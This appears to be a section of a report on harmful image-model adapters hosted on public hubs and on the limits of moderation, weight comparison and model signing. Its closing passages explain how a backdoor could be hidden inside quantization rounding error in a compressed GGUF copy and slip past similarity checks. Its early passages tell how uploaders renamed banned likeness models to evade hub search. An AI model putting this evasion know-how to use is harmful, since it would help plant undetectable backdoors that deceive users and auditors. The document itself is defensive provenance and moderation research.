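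Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes. They gave the models names such as "LORA" and "Test model" so that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. But they also built a separate website where anyone can enter a model's old name and get a link to the new copy.

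In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models that advertise something the hubs' policies prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, of which 95% were adapters. The total includes duplicates on different hubs, and 38% of the models were included at least partly for infringing intellectual property, such as an early one that draws Pokémon, so it isn't a count of dangerous models. But 935 of the models imitated real people, and 1,105 advertised sexual content involving minors.

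A keyword search found only 621 of these models on Hugging Face. Following links from CivArchive, a site that catalogues image models from other hubs, turned up 3,820 files in 942 Hugging Face repositories. About 80% of those repositories had an empty model card or none. Keyword searches therefore miss many of these models, and the total of 23,947 is probably too low in that respect.

CivArchive also listed 997 models that Civitai had already removed. They make up 12% of the harmful models on CivArchive and 4% of all harmful models in the study. Readers of the paper's abstract could think the 12% applies to the whole collection.

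*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face match coded terms associated with abuse. This count may overstate the number of abusive models, because the terms include "realistic" and "girl", which also appear in the names of many harmless models.

### How hubs moderate them

Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, according to Wang, Xu and Lin. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that the site's automatic scans look for hostile code and accidentally published secrets. Those scans wouldn't flag an adapter for making deepfakes. Users have to find such an adapter before they can report it, and the response can be slow. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a case in which some models stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests.

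The rules are also open to interpretation. Hawkins and colleagues believe that models of real people probably break Hugging Face's ban on content published without its subjects' consent. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models that recreate a person's likeness. Both agree that the policy prohibits sexual content made without consent, but an adapter's page may not show any sexual content.

Hosted apps have a similar problem. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested whether nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face would undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. Only 3% of the apps it audited showed any sign of checking the output. Two days after the report came out, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face in a letter what review it had applied before such apps became public.

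A hub can block harmful models if it looks for them itself. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse material. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether hosted apps can produce non-consensual sexual images.

Weight-based search would probably help moderators more than abusers, because abusers can already use websites to find out where to look. Wang, Xu and Lin recommend that hubs share hashes of banned models. A hash, or checksum, can identify only exact copies, while comparing weights could also identify copies that someone has compressed or trained a little further.

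Finding a harmful model that nobody has reported is harder. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes inspecting a model's weights as one of several checks that don't require moderators to generate images, which could be illegal. The paper leaves the experiments to future work. ProbeX's results are encouraging, but they are for everyday objects and animals, not people's faces.

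A public search engine that could identify the person an adapter was trained to imitate would also help stalkers. Hubs should restrict that kind of search to their moderators, and general search tools should leave out models a hub has flagged or removed.

### Models that outsiders can't compare

An auditor needs the weights of both models to compare them. If a company adapts an open model and sells access to it without publishing the new weights, outsiders can't compare them with the parent's. The same is true of a model in a private repository. Outsiders can still study a paid service's answers, but they may not be able to get any from a private model.

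Scrutiny is uneven because outsiders can only compare weights that have been published. Huawei, Upstage and Naver exposed themselves to accusations by publishing theirs, while a competitor that kept a copied model private would have avoided any test. Frequent public accusations could therefore give companies a reason to publish less. A neutral examiner could compare private weights under a confidentiality agreement, but only if the developer cooperated or a court ordered it.

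Weight-based audits can't check some public models either. Bin Adil and Aamir left four of 41 base models out of modelDNA's library because their repositories offered only an older file format. The program also can't read some compressed formats, and it can't recognise a parent that isn't in the library.

### Would documentation and signatures be enough?

A hub could require every uploader to name the model's parent and training data, and to sign the files. An honest record can include things that weights don't show, such as distillation, private agreements and the licence of the training data. If each record also included the hash of the parent's files, an auditor could trace a model back to its base model without any statistics.

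The technology for signing exists. The industry group OpenSSF has released version 1.0 of a tool that can sign models of any size and format. It works like this:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The developer signs the list with a secret key. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the developer can instead log in to an existing account and get a certificate that is valid for a short time.
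3. Anyone who downloads the model computes the hashes again and checks them against the signed list.

Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. The log makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model secretly in the company's name. In a copying dispute, a dated log entry could help show which developer had the weights first.

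Google (2025) argues that signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use would prevent most kinds of tampering in between. But Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training system. If somebody has, the developer will sign the compromised model.

Few hubs have made signing routine. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, and IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. OpenSSF presents work on Sigstore at Kaggle, another hub, as an example for others. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face let uploaders sign changes to a repository but had no stated policy on signing.

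Few people are likely to check the signatures. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to download the files, install a separate program and run a command. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes signature checks during downloads as still manual. An add-on can check signatures automatically before a model starts, but only if the system's operators have set it up.

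Even if every hub began requiring signatures and documentation, the undocumented models already uploaded would remain. Jewitt and colleagues counted about 1.35 million Hugging Face models without a `base_model` tag. Only 7.7% of all the models they counted had any likes, so many uploaders have little reason to return and document their models. A hub could hide undocumented models, but that would also hide some useful ones.

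Mandatory fields can also contain mistakes. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong. A signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true, so comparing weights would still help to check whether the named parent is the real one.

### What a signature can't show about a compressed copy

Many people run compressed copies of models made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature doesn't cover these copies, because compression changes the files. The person who made a copy can sign it, but a dishonest person could also sign a copy with a backdoor.

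The best check on a compressed model is to repeat the compression and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. This is mainly because the format has no field for details such as compiler settings, which can slightly change how the weights are rounded.

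The problem is less serious than the result of zero out of 198 suggests. For 148 of the repositories, the original weights and other main inputs were available. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the model cards alone, but after working out two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every system they tested, with almost no loss of quality, and hubs could ask uploaders to use it.

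An exact rebuild is much stronger evidence than a similarity score. In the compressed copy of Mistral-7B, rounding changed the weights by about 6% of their length, roughly three times as much as a light fine-tune can change them. Someone could therefore hide a backdoor in a change smaller than the normal rounding error without making the overall score look unusual. Liu and Tsai tried more sensitive statistics, but those also failed to detect a targeted edit.

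An exact rebuild would reveal even a one-bit change. But it shows only that the copy matches the original. If the original has a backdoor, both can still carry valid signatures.
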